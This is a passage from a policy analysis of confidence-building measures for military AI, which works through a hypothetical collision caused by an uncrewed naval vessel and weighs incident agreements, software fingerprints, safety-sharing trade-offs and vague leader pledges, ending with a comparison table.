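In the first hour, he would know from a marking that software was steering the vessel and that calling it by radio was pointless. An incidents agreement would define how much room the vessel should have left, so he could report a specific breach and not just an attack. If the area was closed to uncrewed vessels, his government could have complained before the collision, but it would also have more reason to suspect a deliberate intrusion. A ban on uncrewed nuclear platforms would give his government some reason to assume that the vessel carried no nuclear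 weapon.

The owner could use the incident channel to report when it lost contact and to say that it gave no order to ram. It could not yet explain what happened, because the evidence is aboard a vessel it cannot reach. Its denial would also do little to convince the rival, since a guilty government would send the same message. Suppose the rival initially thinks there is a 30 percent chance that someone ordered the ramming, and that an innocent owner would certainly deny it while a guilty one would do so 90 percent of the time. The denial would lower the rival's estimate only to about 28 percent.

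Stopping every other vessel of the same type, in view of the rival's ships, would be far more persuasive. If an innocent owner would do this 90 percent of the time and a guilty one only 20 percent, the rival's suspicion would fall from 30 percent to about 9 percent. The Political Declaration's promise of an off switch would matter here if the owner had kept that promise and the switch worked on vessels that still had a communications link.

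The leaders' general statements would not help in the first hour, and Bessent's version of the Shenzhen agreement could do harm. Under that version, humans are always involved in military decisions, so the rival may conclude that a human approved this one. The owner would then have to admit either that it broke its promise or that it meant something weaker by "involved".

During the first day, naval attachés could exchange radar tracks and video under an incidents agreement, and signed footage would help both governments dismiss the forgeries probably circulating by then. The developer could check whether a recent update had changed how the software judges turning ships, and whether other customers had reported the same fault. A system card might already list the fault as a known weakness. That would make an accident a more believable explanation, but it would also raise the question of why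 the navy had sent the vessel into crowded waters.

A month would allow a proper investigation. If the owner had deposited a fingerprint of the software beforehand, investigators could confirm that nobody had altered it and replay the collision. The navies could change their rules at a review meeting and turn the collision into a shared test, which each would run on its own vessels without showing the other its code. They could then rehearse a similar accident in a table-top exercise. Vienna Document notices would contribute little, because the document's rules do not cover ships operating independently. The UN talks might still be two years from producing a text.

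The measures that help most in the first hour are therefore those the two navies agreed on in detail before the collision. No agreement that the United States and China had announced by early December 2026 contains such detail.

### Does sharing safety help the enemy?

A state that helps its rival build safer AI may face more reliable weapons in the next war. Shoker and colleagues reply that safety and performance are separate lines of research, so developers can share their safety work while keeping their performance work secret. They cite as evidence the safety evaluations that commercial laboratories often publish.

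This argument is more convincing for a chatbot than for a weapon. Teaching a chatbot to refuse questions about bombs does not make it better at physics, but a drone that stops mistaking ambulances for tanks is also better at finding tanks. States can still choose what to share. A method for recalling a drone after a ceasefire, or for avoiding collisions in peacetime, helps an enemy much less than a better method for recognising targets does.

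Whether sharing is worthwhile also depends on how likely a government thinks accidental and deliberate wars are. Suppose a rival's faulty drones create a 0.5 percent chance of accidental war each year, sharing would halve that chance, and such a war would do 1,000 units of damage. Sharing then prevents an average of 2.5 units of damage a year. Suppose it also improves the rival's weapons enough to add 100 units to the damage of a deliberate war. Sharing is then worthwhile only if the yearly chance of a deliberate war is below 2.5 percent. The numbers are invented, but the example shows why the objection is strongest for a government that already expects to be attacked.

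### Do vague pledges do harm?

One argument against vague pledges is that they can create false confidence, which also worried critics of the Helsinki rules. A government may relax its own precautions because it believes its rival has made a promise that the rival understood differently.

Shoker and colleagues see advantages in starting with voluntary measures. These attract governments that would not risk their reputation on a treaty, need fewer parties and are easy to revise as the technology changes. They can also grow into formal rules. But their flexibility makes them easy to abandon, and the European measures took 11 years, from 1975 to 1986, and a change of Soviet leaders to become formal.

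The danger depends on how much governments rely on the pledge. They are unlikely to dismantle a warning system because of Bessent's interview, so the pledge will probably do little harm in peacetime. It could do more harm after an accident, when each side looks up what the other promised. Governments could remove much of this risk with a page of definitions stating which decisions the pledge covers, what the human must do, and what each side will report if a system acts without a human.

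| Measure | Shared fear | Checking | Control |
|---|---|---|---|
| Political Declaration, 2023 | Weak, since China and Russia are absent | None | Its main strength, if states keep their promises |
| Biden–Xi statement, 2024 | Yes, at little cost to either side | None, and little needed | Strong over launch, but silent on warning software |
| US–China incident channel, 2026 | Partly | Little needed to open it, but explanations need evidence | Depends on what each side knows about its systems and companies |
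| Trump–Xi understanding, 2026 | Unclear | None | Unclear without written terms |
| UN talks, to 2028 | Wide support, but Russia objects | Not settled | Not settled |
| Autonomous incidents agreement | Yes, if both sides have vessels at risk | Good, by watching behaviour | Good, if engineers can program the rules |
| Markings | Partly | Weak, since a navy can lie | Fails if the signal does not follow changes of mode |
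| Closed areas | Partly | Good, if all uncrewed vessels are banned | Weak under jamming |
| Ban on uncrewed nuclear launch platforms | Weak for Russia | Partial | Strong, since a crew stays with the weapon |
| AI notices under the Vienna Document | Weak without Russia and China | Shows equipment, not software | Good among those taking part |
| Six workshop measures, 2023 | Partly | Best for shared tests, weak for incident reports | Needs companies to cooperate |
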